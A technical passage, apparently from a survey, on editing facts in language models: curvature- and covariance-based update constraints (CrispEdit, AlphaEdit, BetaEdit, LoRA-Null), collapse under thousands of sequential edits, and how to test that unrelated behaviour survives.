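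For a language model, this distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's next-token predictions before and after the edit. This is because the usual loss is log Σ exp(z_i) minus the score of the correct token, and the second term is linear in the scores z, so it contributes nothing to the distance. The constraint therefore limits changes in the predictions even if they would improve the loss, just as the objective of Gupta and colleagues penalises any change in a layer's output.

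### Two small matrices in place of a huge one

In Llama-3-8B, W has about 59 million entries, so the part of G that concerns this one matrix would have more than three quadrillion. CrispEdit uses an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). Let g be the gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to W is then g k^T, so the curvature depends on products of entries of g and k. K-FAC treats the two as independent and stores two averages:

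A = E[k k^T] and S = E[g g^T].

A is the key covariance C under another name. S records how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction of the layer's output. Together they have about 222 million entries in Llama-3-8B. The approximate damage from an update, as the quadratic formula measures it, is

½ trace(S Δ C Δ^T).

If S were the identity matrix, this would be half the expected disturbance, so the covariance constraint is the special case in which every output direction matters equally.

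The K-FAC approximation shares two weaknesses with the covariance constraint. Because it treats keys and gradients as independent, it can't represent an output direction whose importance varies with the input. It also handles each layer separately, so it misses the combined effect of CrispEdit's updates to five layers of Llama-3-8B.

### The projected step

The eigenvectors of C are input directions, as before. Each eigenvector of S is an output direction, and its eigenvalue measures the model's sensitivity to that direction. The curvature of the loss along a change in how W maps input direction j to output direction i is the product of the two eigenvalues, λ_i^out λ_j^in.

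At every training step, CrispEdit computes the gradient Q of the edit loss, rewrites it in terms of these directions, sets the entries with high curvature to zero, and converts the result back:

Q_proj = U_out ((U_out^T Q U_in) ⊙ M) U_in^T.

The columns of U_in and U_out are the eigenvectors of C and S, respectively, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The mask M contains a 1 where the curvature is at or below a cut-off and a 0 elsewhere. CrispEdit sets the cut-off using an energy threshold γ between 0 and 1, so that it blocks the smallest number of directions that together hold a share γ of the total curvature. The calculation never forms the full projector, and later edits can reuse the eigenvectors.

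The projection does not enforce ε. The permitted directions have low but usually nonzero curvature, so a large enough change along them still does damage. Only the learning rate and early stopping limit the size of the change, whereas AlphaEdit limits it with a ridge penalty.

The optimiser may be another source of leakage. Ikram and colleagues project the gradient before updating the weights, but they use Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. If Adam rescales the gradient after the projection, the update can move the weights partly in blocked directions.

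### An example with two outputs

Take the earlier keys with C = diag(100, 1), and let W have two outputs, with S = diag(1, 0.001). The model's predictions are then a thousand times less sensitive to the second output than to the first. With γ = 0.99, CrispEdit and a projection based only on C block different entries of W:

| Change in W | Curvature | Projection using C alone | CrispEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
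| Input 1 to output 1 | 100 | blocked | blocked |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 1 | allowed | blocked |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0.1 | blocked | allowed |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 0.001 | allowed | allowed |

The first input is strongly active on the reference text, so a covariance projection blocks edits to the weights connecting it to either output. CrispEdit allows edits to the weight connecting it to the second output, because changing that output barely affects the model's loss.

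Suppose the gradient of the edit loss has the same size in all four entries, and we take a step of size 1 in each permitted entry. CrispEdit's step has an expected disturbance to the layer's output of 101, against 2 for the covariance projection. Its estimated damage to the predictions is 0.05, against 0.50, so it changes the model's behaviour far less if S is accurate.

### Why the nesting of null spaces proves little

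Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, the null space of the reference keys lies inside the null space of G. If Δk = 0 for every reference key, the layer's output on the reference text does not change. Nothing computed after the layer changes either, so the curvature along Δ is zero. The converse is false because an update can change the layer's output without changing the model's output. They conclude that AlphaEdit and Adam-NSCL solve a more restrictive version of CrispEdit's problem.

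This holds for exact null spaces, but no editor uses those. The exact null space of the keys normally contains only the zero update, which lies inside any other null space. Once both methods apply a cut-off, the updates that the covariance projection allows may no longer lie inside the set that CrispEdit allows. In the two-output example, the covariance projection allows the second input to affect the first output, while CrispEdit blocks it.

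AlphaEdit's projection is not especially restrictive in practice, since its usual cut-off leaves nearly all input directions free. Ikram and colleagues themselves make a similar point, arguing that AlphaEdit damages general abilities because it only loosely approximates the null space. Any advantage CrispEdit has would therefore come from choosing better which directions to block, and only experiments can show whether it does.

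### Testing the curvature on a small network

The exact Hessian is too large to compute for a language model, so Ikram and colleagues compared constraints on LeNet-5, a small image classifier. They trained it to 99 percent accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, while trying to keep its accuracy on digits. They projected the fine-tuning steps using the exact Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, K-FAC, a refined version of K-FAC, or the covariance of the activations as in Adam-NSCL. For each, they varied γ to measure the trade-off between performance on digits and on clothing.

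The exact Hessian gave a good trade-off, and the Gauss-Newton Hessian came close. Both versions of K-FAC stayed reasonably close to the Gauss-Newton curve. The activation covariance did clearly worse, which supports the claim that information about the loss helps. This comparison is fairer than most comparisons of editors because the five runs differ only in the matrix that defines the projection.

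In this test, however, Ikram and colleagues recomputed the projector whenever the weights had moved by more than 25 percent. When CrispEdit makes a batch of edits to a language model, it computes the curvature once, at the original weights, and keeps using it. The small test therefore doesn't show how well an outdated projector works.

### Choosing the energy threshold

Ikram and colleagues also varied γ on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, making 3,000 edits from ZsRE or CounterFact with 10,000 Wikipedia samples as reference text. Each edit score in the table is the share of edited questions that the model answered correctly in free text, as judged by another language model. Before editing, the model scored 73.5 percent on GSM8K.

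| γ | ZsRE edits (%) | GSM8K after ZsRE (%) | CounterFact edits (%) | GSM8K after CounterFact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| 0.6 | 77.8 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 75.0 |
| 0.7 | 80.5 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 72.5 |
| 0.9 | 71.2 | 73.0 | 79.4 | 76.5 |
| 0.99 | 37.8 | 73.0 | 51.6 | 76.5 |

The CrispEdit paper describes the method as reasonably robust down to γ = 0.5. This holds for ZsRE, but on CounterFact at that setting the model lost 30 points on GSM8K, and its IFEval instruction-following score fell from 69.3 to 50.4 percent. At γ = 0.6 and above, GSM8K stayed within a few points of its original score. Each benchmark score comes from only 200 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

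A loose constraint also made the edits less successful. On CounterFact, the success rate rose from 45.5 to 79.4 percent as the constraint tightened from γ = 0.5 to 0.9, presumably because a damaged model has trouble writing any correct answer. Above 0.9, the constraint started to block the edits. The best γ differs between the two datasets, so CrispEdit's γ still needs tuning, much as MEMIT's λ does.

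### When output sensitivity cancels

Kwon and colleagues prove a result that seems to make S pointless. They minimise trace(S Δ C Δ^T), the same measure of damage, among updates that fit the edits exactly, so that ΔK1 = R. The solution is

Δ = R (K1^T C^-1 K1)^-1 K1^T C^-1.

This is EMMET's formula, and it does not contain S. Any other exact fit can be written as Δ + N, where N K1 = 0. Its damage is the damage from Δ, plus a term for N that cannot be negative, plus the cross term 2 trace(S Δ C N^T). The product Δ C ends in K1^T, so the cross term contains K1^T N^T, which is zero because it is the transpose of N K1. Therefore no other exact fit does less damage, whatever S is. If S has some zero eigenvalues, other updates may do equally little damage, as Kwon and colleagues note in their appendix.

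S cancels because R already specifies how the layer's output must change for every edited key. ROME and EMMET choose that change while searching for a target value, before they use the covariance. CrispEdit has no target value and trains the weights directly on the desired answer, so it can produce "baseball" through output directions that have little effect on the model's loss on the reference text.

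In the two-output example, suppose an edit with key (1, 1) succeeds whenever the two outputs rise by a total of 1. If the search for a target value splits the change equally, the best exact update has an estimated damage of 0.124, and using S cannot reduce it. An editor that could also choose the split would put 99.9 percent of the change into the second output, reducing the estimated damage to about 0.0005. ROME could get some of this reduction by adding a penalty of r^T S r to its search for the target value.

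Kwon and colleagues' theorem covers MEMIT only in the limit of an exact fit. At an ordinary λ, S is missing from MEMIT's formula because its objective never included S. Putting S into the penalty would change the update by giving sensitive output directions a larger λ than insensitive ones. With λ = 1 in the example, this modified MEMIT would make about 50 percent of the intended change in the first output and 99.9 percent in the second.

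Kwon and colleagues are right that in ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as they stand, the reference text affects the update only through C. In CrispEdit, the reference text also determines S. This might help to explain why Wikipedia text was enough for CrispEdit to preserve mathematics, if different kinds of text overlap more in their sensitive output directions than in their input directions. Neither paper tests this.

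### Protecting knowledge during low-rank fine-tuning

Covariance constraints can also help a model keep its general knowledge when it is fine-tuned on a new skill. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method, freezes W and trains an added product BL of two thin matrices. L reduces the layer's input to r numbers, often 128, and B turns these into a change in the output.

*CorDA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the covariance C to choose where this training starts. It runs 256 general-knowledge questions through the model, computes C for each layer, and splits the product WC into components by singular value decomposition. Multiplying these by C^-1 turns them back into components of W. The largest components contribute most to the layer's output on the questions, so CorDA freezes them and trains only the r smallest.

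*LoRA-Null* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the r input directions that such questions use least. One version trains both B and L, so L can drift towards directions that matter. The other freezes L, which keeps every update within the chosen directions. Freezing L is far stricter than AlphaEdit, since it permits only about a hundred input directions out of several thousand.

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics and tested its general knowledge with three sets of questions. The table gives results for two of them. On the third, WebQS, every model listed, including the original, scored between 5.8 and 6.9 percent. All the methods in the table trained the same number of parameters.

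| Method | TriviaQA (%) | NQ Open (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.5 | 18.8 | not reported |
| LoRA | 46.0 | 1.2 | 43.0 |
| CorDA | 49.0 | 7.2 | 41.5 |
| LoRA-Null, both matrices trained | 50.0 | 8.0 | 44.4 |
| LoRA-Null, L frozen | 51.2 | 9.7 | 45.0 |

Both methods preserved more knowledge than LoRA on TriviaQA and NQ Open, and LoRA-Null also learned slightly more mathematics. With L frozen, the model still lost about half of its NQ Open score, although the protected activations came from NQ Open questions. Tang and colleagues prove that each layer's output on such inputs stays approximately the same, but small errors can add up across layers.

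The choice of reference text matters here too. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with mathematics, training the smallest components of W without any covariance left the NQ Open score at 4.2 percent. Using a covariance from Wikipedia text raised it to 7.2 percent, and using one from NQ Open questions raised it to 9.4 percent. A follow-up, *Dynamic Context-oriented Decomposition for Task-aware Low-rank Adaptation with Less Forgetting* (2025), lets each layer select from a pool of covariance matrices and finds that a small pool provides most of the benefit.

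Methods that use a covariance do not consistently outperform methods without one. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on code, MiLoRA, which trains the smallest components of W and uses no reference text, kept the model's NQ Open score at 14.9 percent. LoRA-Null with L frozen kept it at 13.7 percent, and the two methods scored almost the same on HumanEval (47.0 and 47.2 percent).

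## Making many edits, including overlapping and conflicting ones

The constraints described so far protect a model during a single solve. But facts keep changing, so a deployed model needs further edits, each applied to weights that earlier edits have modified. Most editors break a model within a few hundred to a few thousand such edits, and edits with overlapping keys worsen the damage.

### How small disturbances add up

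After N edits, the total change to W is Δ₁ + … + Δ_N, and its expected disturbance is

Σ trace(Δᵢ C Δᵢ^T) + 2 Σ trace(Δᵢ C Δⱼ^T),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of edits. MEMIT keeps each term of the first sum small. It does nothing about the pairs, because each solve measures change from the current weights, not from the original ones.

Suppose each edit shifts some unrelated output by 4 percent of the length of a typical residual. If the shifts point in random directions, the total shift after N edits grows with √N, reaching about four residual lengths after 10,000 edits. If they all point the same way, the total grows with N and reaches 400 residual lengths.

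Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, followed this process on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using CounterFact samples in which no subject appeared twice. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded until some point between 100 and 1,000 edits, but specificity fell steadily and the model slowly lost some earlier edits. Then a single edit would disable the model. It forgot almost all earlier edits, stopped accepting new ones and failed at language tasks such as sentiment analysis. Gupta et al. call these two phases gradual and catastrophic forgetting.

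ROME and MEMIT reached the second phase, collapse, for different reasons. The facts that disabled a model under ROME also disabled a fresh copy when edited first, and these edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. The same research group later traced them to an inconsistency in ROME's original code. MEMIT lasted for about 1,400 single edits on GPT-J, and the edit at which it failed did not disable a fresh model, so the collapse came from accumulated edits. GPT-J's language-task scores held up until then, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before it collapsed.

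### Why the weights grow

In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits with each of four editors. In every run, the norm of the edited matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) kept rising. Ordinary fine-tuning also increases norms, but it enlarges all the matrices together, while editing enlarges only a few.

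Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain the growth with a short calculation. Take C to be the identity. An exact edit then removes the part of W that acts on the key k and puts in a part that returns the new value v, so

‖W_new‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v‖² − ‖W k‖²)/‖k‖².

The norm of W grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In Llama-3 and GPT-J, both lengths increased with the norm of W, but the new value's length increased faster. A larger W therefore leads to longer new values, which make W larger still, so the norm grows roughly exponentially. Consistent with this, the norms measured during MEMIT runs lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

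MEMIT's cap on each edit might not stop this loop, because the cap is a fraction of the hidden state's norm and grows with it.

The growth also changes what later layers receive. Every module adds its output to the same hidden state, so a few very large outputs can dominate it. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The norms of the edited matrices doubled with AlphaEdit and grew more than tenfold with MEMIT. The feed-forward output of layer 8 made up about 1 percent of the summed norms of all modules' outputs before editing, 7 percent after editing with AlphaEdit, and almost 40 percent after editing with MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together made up 85 percent.

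Gupta, Fang and colleagues found a related change in the direction of hidden states. They trained linear classifiers to tell apart the hidden states of different layers in the unedited GPT-2 XL, and these were almost perfectly accurate. After 2,000 ROME edits, the same classifiers often assigned states from just after the edited layer to the wrong layer. Later layers were evidently receiving inputs unlike those they were trained on.

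These shifts also make C out of date. The reference text still produces the same keys in the lowest edited layer, because nothing below that layer has changed. The higher edited layers compute their keys from altered hidden states, but MEMIT still uses a C measured on the unedited model.

### The history term

The history term that AlphaEdit uses to protect past edits also fits into MEMIT's objective. With the keys of past edits in Kp, the editor minimises

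λ trace(ΔCΔ^T) + ‖ΔKp‖² + ‖ΔK1 − R‖²,

and setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = R K1^T (λC + KpKp^T + K1K1^T)^-1.

The added KpKp^T is a running sum of k k^T, so it takes as much storage as C however many edits it covers.

Suppose λC = I, W has a single output, and two edits have keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Each edit has a residual of 1 just before we apply it. The first update is (0.5, 0) with or without history.

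| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Second update | (0.40, 0.30) | (0.24, 0.36) |
| Its effect on the output for k₁ | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Share of the second edit achieved | 50% | 40% |
| Norm of the two updates combined | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The history term steers the second update away from the direction that the first edit used, which weakens the second edit. *MetaKE* gives the share of the intended change that MEMIT achieves as ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ = k^T(λC + KpKp^T)^-1 k. Adding keys to the history can only lower ρ, so an edit to a given key achieves less the later it is made.

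With one layer and with keys and targets fixed in advance, the history term makes edits applied one at a time end at exactly the same weights as a single batch. The first solve minimizes its objective, so a further change Δ raises that objective by exactly λ trace(ΔCΔ^T) + ‖Δk₁‖². The second solve adds this increase to its own error, so it minimizes the same objective as the batch. If W starts at zero and both targets in the example are 1, both methods give (0.643, 0.214) and achieve 64 percent of each edit.

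Real runs differ from this because the editor searches for each target on an already edited model, and the keys in the upper layers shift. Sugawara and Okada cite this key shift as a reason their exact rule for merging edits holds only approximately in practice.

### BetaEdit's theorem

In their work on BetaEdit, Liu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why a history term, which protects past edits, should also protect general abilities. They assume that no two updates conflict, meaning that the sum of the products of matching entries is at least zero for every pair. The theorem then states that, for more than one edit, the combined update has a smaller norm with the history term than without it. They argue that the history term makes each new update more nearly perpendicular to the old ones. In the example above, it reduces the sum of products from 0.20 to 0.12.

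The theorem is too strong as stated. If the two keys are at right angles and λC = I, history doesn't change the edits, so the norms are equal. With λC = diag(1, 0.01) and the original two keys, history raises the combined norm from 1.677 to 1.687, because it pushes the second edit further into a direction where λC penalizes change only lightly. Both cases satisfy the no-conflict condition, so the theorem describes a tendency, and the experiments are better evidence.

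Those experiments show a very large effect. Liu and colleagues ran BetaEdit on CounterFact with and without history, making one edit at a time.

| Model and number of edits | Efficacy without → with history (%) | MMLU without → with history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 300 | 79.7 → 96.8 | 57.0 → 60.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, 2,000 | 0 → 95.6 | 10.0 → 59.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 2,000 | 0 → 97.1 | 10.0 → 62.4 |
| GPT-J, 2,000 | 0 → 98.0 | 10.0 → 25.0 |

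The MMLU scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four answer letters. A model that always chose the same letter would score about 10, and one that guessed randomly about 25. So all three models had collapsed without history. GPT-J's 25.0 shows only that it had not collapsed, since it can't do the test anyway.

Liu and colleagues ran a control to help separate the effect of edit history from that of a heavier penalty. They replaced the past keys in MEMIT's history term with the same number of keys from randomly chosen subjects. This reduced the total weight change somewhat but also made the edits less successful. The history term seems to work because it protects the directions that past edits used, and not merely because it restrains every update more.

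### Ten thousand edits, one at a time

Liu and colleagues then extended the runs to 10,000 single edits and gave a history term to MEMIT, AlphaEdit and the other editors of that family. These are results for Llama-3-8B, counting only the model's top answer:

| Editor | CounterFact efficacy (%) | CounterFact specificity (%) | ZsRE efficacy (%) | ZsRE specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.3 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 37.2 |
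| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 93.2 | 44.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BetaEdit | 73.2 | 10.2 | 96.6 | 43.9 |

On CounterFact, every editor except BetaEdit scored zero. The model edited with BetaEdit scored 57.4 on MMLU, close to its 60.1 after 300 edits, but it lost about half of its specificity. General knowledge therefore survived much better than facts about neighbouring subjects.

Similarly, on Qwen3-4B, BetaEdit reached 78.5 percent efficacy and the other methods reached zero. BetaEdit's advantage was much smaller in other tests. On CounterFact with GPT-J, AlphaEdit reached 82.6 percent and BetaEdit 86.0. On ZsRE, MEMIT nearly matched BetaEdit with both Llama-3 and Qwen3. CounterFact's false answers probably require larger changes.

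BetaEdit refreshes its projector every 1,000 edits so that it also protects past edits. It recomputes the eigenvectors of λK0K0^T + KpKp^T and then permits changes only in directions with an eigenvalue below 0.02. The history term protects the edits made since the last refresh. Without any refresh, Llama-3 collapsed within 5,000 edits on both datasets. Qwen3 still had 92.7 percent efficacy on ZsRE after 5,000 edits but had collapsed by 10,000. On GPT-J, removing the refresh lowered CounterFact efficacy by less than five points, even after 10,000 edits.

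Liu and colleagues also added the refreshed projector to MEMIT, EMMET and a related editor called PMET, and all three remained usable for 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J and Llama-3. A fixed projector seems much less useful. After 5,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3, MEMIT with history and no projector was still working, while BetaEdit without the refresh had collapsed. The two may have used different values of λ, which would explain part of the gap.

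Blocking the directions of past edits eventually uses up the dimensions available for new ones. In Llama-3-8B, a projector that fully protected 10,000 independent keys would leave at most about 4,300 of the 14,336 dimensions for later edits.

### Limits on individual updates

Several remedies reduce each update without recording what earlier edits did. RECT sets the small entries of Δ to zero, and PRUNE shrinks unusually large singular values of the accumulated change. The simplest remedy is to increase λ. Liu and colleagues found that using RECT or doubling MEMIT's λ to 30,000 slowed the growth of the total change but made editing less effective. After 300 CounterFact edits to Llama-3, efficacy was 84.0 percent with RECT and 88.0 percent with PRUNE, compared with 99.3 percent for MEMIT with history. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was zero with both RECT and PRUNE.

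Liu, Zhu and colleagues limit the new value instead of the update. Their method, Norm-Anchor Scaling, makes trial edits on the unedited model and records the typical length of v. It then rescales every later v to that length, which breaks the loop between long values and large weights. They applied it to four editors on Llama-3-8B, making single edits from CounterFact, and recorded when each run collapsed:

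| Editor | Collapse without rescaling | Collapse with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 edits | 1,500 edits |
| PRUNE | 400 edits | 1,500 edits |
| RECT | 400 edits | 1,400 edits |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 edits | none in 20,877 edits |

RECT and PRUNE lasted no longer than plain MEMIT. Rescaling made every editor last longer without weakening single edits much. Among the quarter of edits that it scaled down most, MEMIT's efficacy fell by 0.8 points and its generalization by 2.8. But after all the CounterFact edits, specificity had fallen from 89.8 to 60.4 percent in the best rescaled run, though efficacy was 98.0 percent.

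A collapsed model scores about 50 percent in these experiments, rather than zero as in the BetaEdit tables, because Liu, Zhu and colleagues only compare the probabilities of the new and old answers. After the full run, PRUNE's efficacy on Llama-3 was 49.9 percent and its specificity was 50.1 percent. The two add up to 100, as expected if the model's preference between the two answers no longer depends on the prompt.

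Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues noticed that edited models gave the new facts far too much probability. With EMMET, Llama-3 gave an edited fact an average probability of 0.99, compared with 0.49 for facts it had learned in training. Their editor, ENCORE, stops searching for the target value v as soon as the new answer is the model's most probable answer to every prompt used in the search. It also penalises the size of the update with a term λ_n‖Δ‖², which adds λ_n I to the matrix that MEMIT inverts and works like AlphaEdit's ridge penalty.

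After 10,000 edits to Llama-3 in batches of 100, MEMIT's efficacy was 49.7 percent. Early stopping alone raised it to 65.8 percent, the penalty alone to 85.7 percent, and the two together to 88.8 percent. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues say the penalty limits the distance from the original weights, but if W in their formula is the current matrix at each batch, it limits only the size of the next step. Pulling W back towards the original weights W₀ would require subtracting λ_n(W − W₀) from R K1^T, which would also gradually erase past edits.

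*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* introduces REVIVE, a method that protects the structure of W itself. Singular value decomposition splits W into separate input-output mappings of different strengths. Random changes of a fixed size lowered Llama-3's language-task scores far more when applied to the strongest mappings than to the weakest. In a MEMIT run with batches of 100, those scores held for about 1,000 edits but had collapsed by 2,000. By then, the directions of the strongest mappings had turned almost at right angles to their original positions. REVIVE removes any part of an update that involves these directions. With it, MEMIT's efficacy on ZsRE was still 83.5 percent after 10,000 edits. The method needs no reference text, but it assumes that the strong directions of W are the ones that matter, whatever inputs the model receives.

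### Several edits to one subject

Edits about one subject can collide because they share nearly the same key. Suppose a batch changes both Michael Jordan's sport and his birthplace, with residuals r₁ and r₂. The same key k then appears twice in K1, and MEMIT's formula gives

Δk = (r₁ + r₂) s/(λ + 2s), where s = k^T C^-1 k.

If s is much larger than λ, this is the average of the two residuals, so neither edit gets its target value. MEMIT-Merge avoids this problem by grouping edits by subject and searching for one value for each group that produces all the new answers.

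Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found a remaining weakness in this solution. Models recalled the edited facts when the prompt used the same sentence form as the edit, but often failed when a user asked a question or gave an instruction. To explain this, they studied 200 samples on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured two lengths, tolerance and drift. Tolerance is how much random noise can be added to the target value before the model stops reliably giving the new answer. It averaged 92.9 for edits of a single fact but only 23.3 for edits of several facts about one subject. Drift is how far the update's contribution to the output moves when the prompt is reworded. It averaged 26.1, slightly more than the tolerance for several facts.

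They attribute the drift to the covariance. C^-1 magnifies differences between keys along directions that are rare in the reference text, so a small change in wording can have a large effect. When they replaced C with the identity matrix, the drift fell to 17.4.

The two-direction example shows when this happens. Take C = diag(100, 1) and an exact edit of (1, 1). If rewording changes the key to (1, 0.7), ROME loses 30 percent of the edit, while the smallest exact update loses 15 percent. If rewording changes the key to (0.7, 1) instead, ROME loses almost nothing and the smallest update again loses 15 percent. The covariance therefore makes an edit fragile to changes along rare directions and robust to changes along common ones. The drop in drift suggests that in Qwen2.5 rewording moves keys far enough along rare directions for the harm to outweigh the benefit. But swapping C for the identity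 also changes the overall strength of the penalty, which could account for some of the difference.

Liu, Si and colleagues go too far in calling the failure deterministic. Both lengths are averages, and they are close together. The tolerance also comes from random noise, while rewording shifts the output in a particular direction that may be more harmful or less harmful than noise.

They also argue that C is redundant because the keys of different subjects are already nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.04. This is the weakest part of their case, because an average hides the close pairs that matter most, and even small overlaps add up over thousands of edits. C also protects the keys of ordinary text and code, not just those of other subjects. Their editor, RoSE, uses the identity matrix in place of C and fits the target value over several kinds of phrasing.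 Fitting the value this way doesn't require giving up C, so it seems the safer change to copy.

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) starts from nearly the opposite premise, that the keys of different subjects share components such as being a proper noun. It finds the few directions that account for most of the total squared length of 10,000 subjects' keys, and removes these from a key before computing the update. It also confines the change in the hidden state to two directions, one for the old answer and one for the new. On Llama-3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5, this gave much higher specificity than AlphaEdit without weakening the edits.

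### Conflicts with protected keys

A strict constraint can also block the intended edit. *AlphaEdit+* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures conflict as the largest absolute cosine similarity between an edit's key and any protected key. The average conflict with past edits was 0.47 on CounterFact and 0.62 on ZsRE, far above the average similarity that Liu, Si and colleagues reported between subjects.

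For two keys of length one with similarity c, in directions that the projector permits, they show that the second edit leaves a share

α(α + 1)/((α + 1)² − c²)

of its residual undone, where α is the ridge penalty. At α = 0.1, that is 9 percent for unrelated keys and 52 percent for identical ones. The formula treats "keep the old output" and "give the new output" as equally important demands on one key and settles about halfway. This is the wrong result if the new edit is meant to correct the old one.

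AlphaEdit+ makes three changes. It reduces the weight of past edits whose keys resemble the new ones, so a past edit with an identical key gets no protection. It makes very large changes gradually, starting with a target halfway between the old and new values. It also relaxes the projection by allowing more directions one at a time, starting with those the reference text uses least, until the objective stops improving appreciably.

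On a test set of edits that conflict with the reference keys, Llama-3's efficacy was 87.8 percent with AlphaEdit and 95.6 percent with AlphaEdit+, while GPT-2 XL's rose from 78.7 to 98.7 percent. On a test set of edits that conflict with each other, Llama-3's efficacy rose from 84.4 to 92.5 percent. Specificity rose slightly in all three cases.

The relaxed projection is still risky because its objective does not penalise disturbing the model's behaviour on the reference text. Permitting another direction can never make that objective worse, so only the stopping rule limits how much protection is lost. BetaEdit's covariance penalty would be a natural addition to the objective.

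Conflicts become much worse if the editor reads keys at the last token of the prompt. Many CounterFact prompts end in the same few words, such as "is", so unrelated edits get similar keys. With this setup, BetaEdit's efficacy on Llama-3 was only 54.7 percent after 300 edits, even with history, and all three models had collapsed by 2,000. When keys were read at the subject's name, BetaEdit lasted for 10,000 edits. Its long runs therefore depend on each edit having a distinct subject, which a long passage or a general instruction may not have.

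### Practical choices

Edits that can wait should go into one batch. On GPT-J, MEMIT handled 10,000 facts in a single batch but broke the model after about 1,400 edits made one at a time. Larger batches need a larger λ. Edits about the same subject should share one target value.

Edits that must be applied immediately need a history term in every edited layer. If a new edit replaces an old one, the editor should first subtract the old key's k k^T from the history so that the formula does not protect the outdated answer. An editor that uses a projector should refresh it about every 1,000 edits. Calculating the norm of each edited matrix takes almost no computation, and a steady rise in the norm is an early warning of collapse.

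The original matrices are also worth keeping, and take up about 590 MB for five layers of Llama-3-8B at 16 bits per number. Subtracting an old update does not give the model that would have existed without it, because the editor computed all later residuals with that update in place. Solving for all current edits in one batch from the original weights is cleaner and also drops outdated edits.

Finding the target values takes most of the time in such a rebuild. At the speed that Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues measured for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, 10,000 edits would take about 24 hours, or nine with early stopping. An editor that computes the targets on the original model can store them and, in later rebuilds, search again only for the facts that have changed.

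## Testing whether unrelated behaviour survived

Covariance and curvature constraints limit quantities that an editor can compute from the weights and a sample of text. Meeting these constraints doesn't establish that the model can still write code or refuse a harmful request, so the editor also has to test the edited model. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. An editor can run the early ones after every batch and the later ones occasionally.

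### Recording the unedited model's behaviour

Every test needs a baseline from the unedited model, with the same prompts, code and generation settings. The answers supplied with a dataset can't replace this baseline. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 of ZsRE's specificity questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With a second language model as the grader, only about 33 percent of its answers agreed with the dataset's. For the other two thirds, the dataset's answer can't show whether an edit preserved the model's behaviour, because the unedited model didn't give that answer. A better baseline is the unedited model's own answer to each question, saved along with its next-token probabilities on a fixed set of texts.

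It also helps to run the unedited model twice to measure how much its answers vary by chance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that individual answers often flip between right and wrong without any change to the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test that measures this variation by comparing two samples from the same model.

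A baseline covers only the tests that somebody thought of in advance. An editor who keeps the original weights can add a test later and run it on both the original and the edited model.

### Disturbance at the edited layer

The expected disturbance, trace(ΔCΔ^T), takes seconds to compute. Δ should be the total change from the original weights, not just the latest update. The editor should compute the disturbance with the C used for editing, then again with covariances from text that was not used to estimate C. A much higher result on fresh text of the same kind suggests that the original sample was too small, while a much higher result on code or mathematics suggests that the sample lacked that kind of text, as in the three-direction example.

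In the higher edited layers, the keys also change, so the formula captures only part of the change in a layer's output. To measure the full change, one can run the same text through the original and edited models and compare that layer's outputs.

This test can't measure how later layers change the disturbance. Liu, Xu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, varying λ from 150 to 1,500,000. Between the strongest and weakest constraints, the average change on reference keys at the first edited layer grew about 2,900-fold, while the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models' predictions on neighbouring prompts grew only 37-fold. The disturbance is useful for comparing two candidate updates, but no particular value marks the point at which behaviour breaks.

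### Output distributions and perplexity

Comparing the original and edited models' next-token predictions on varied text accounts for the later layers. The simplest measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises when the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next.

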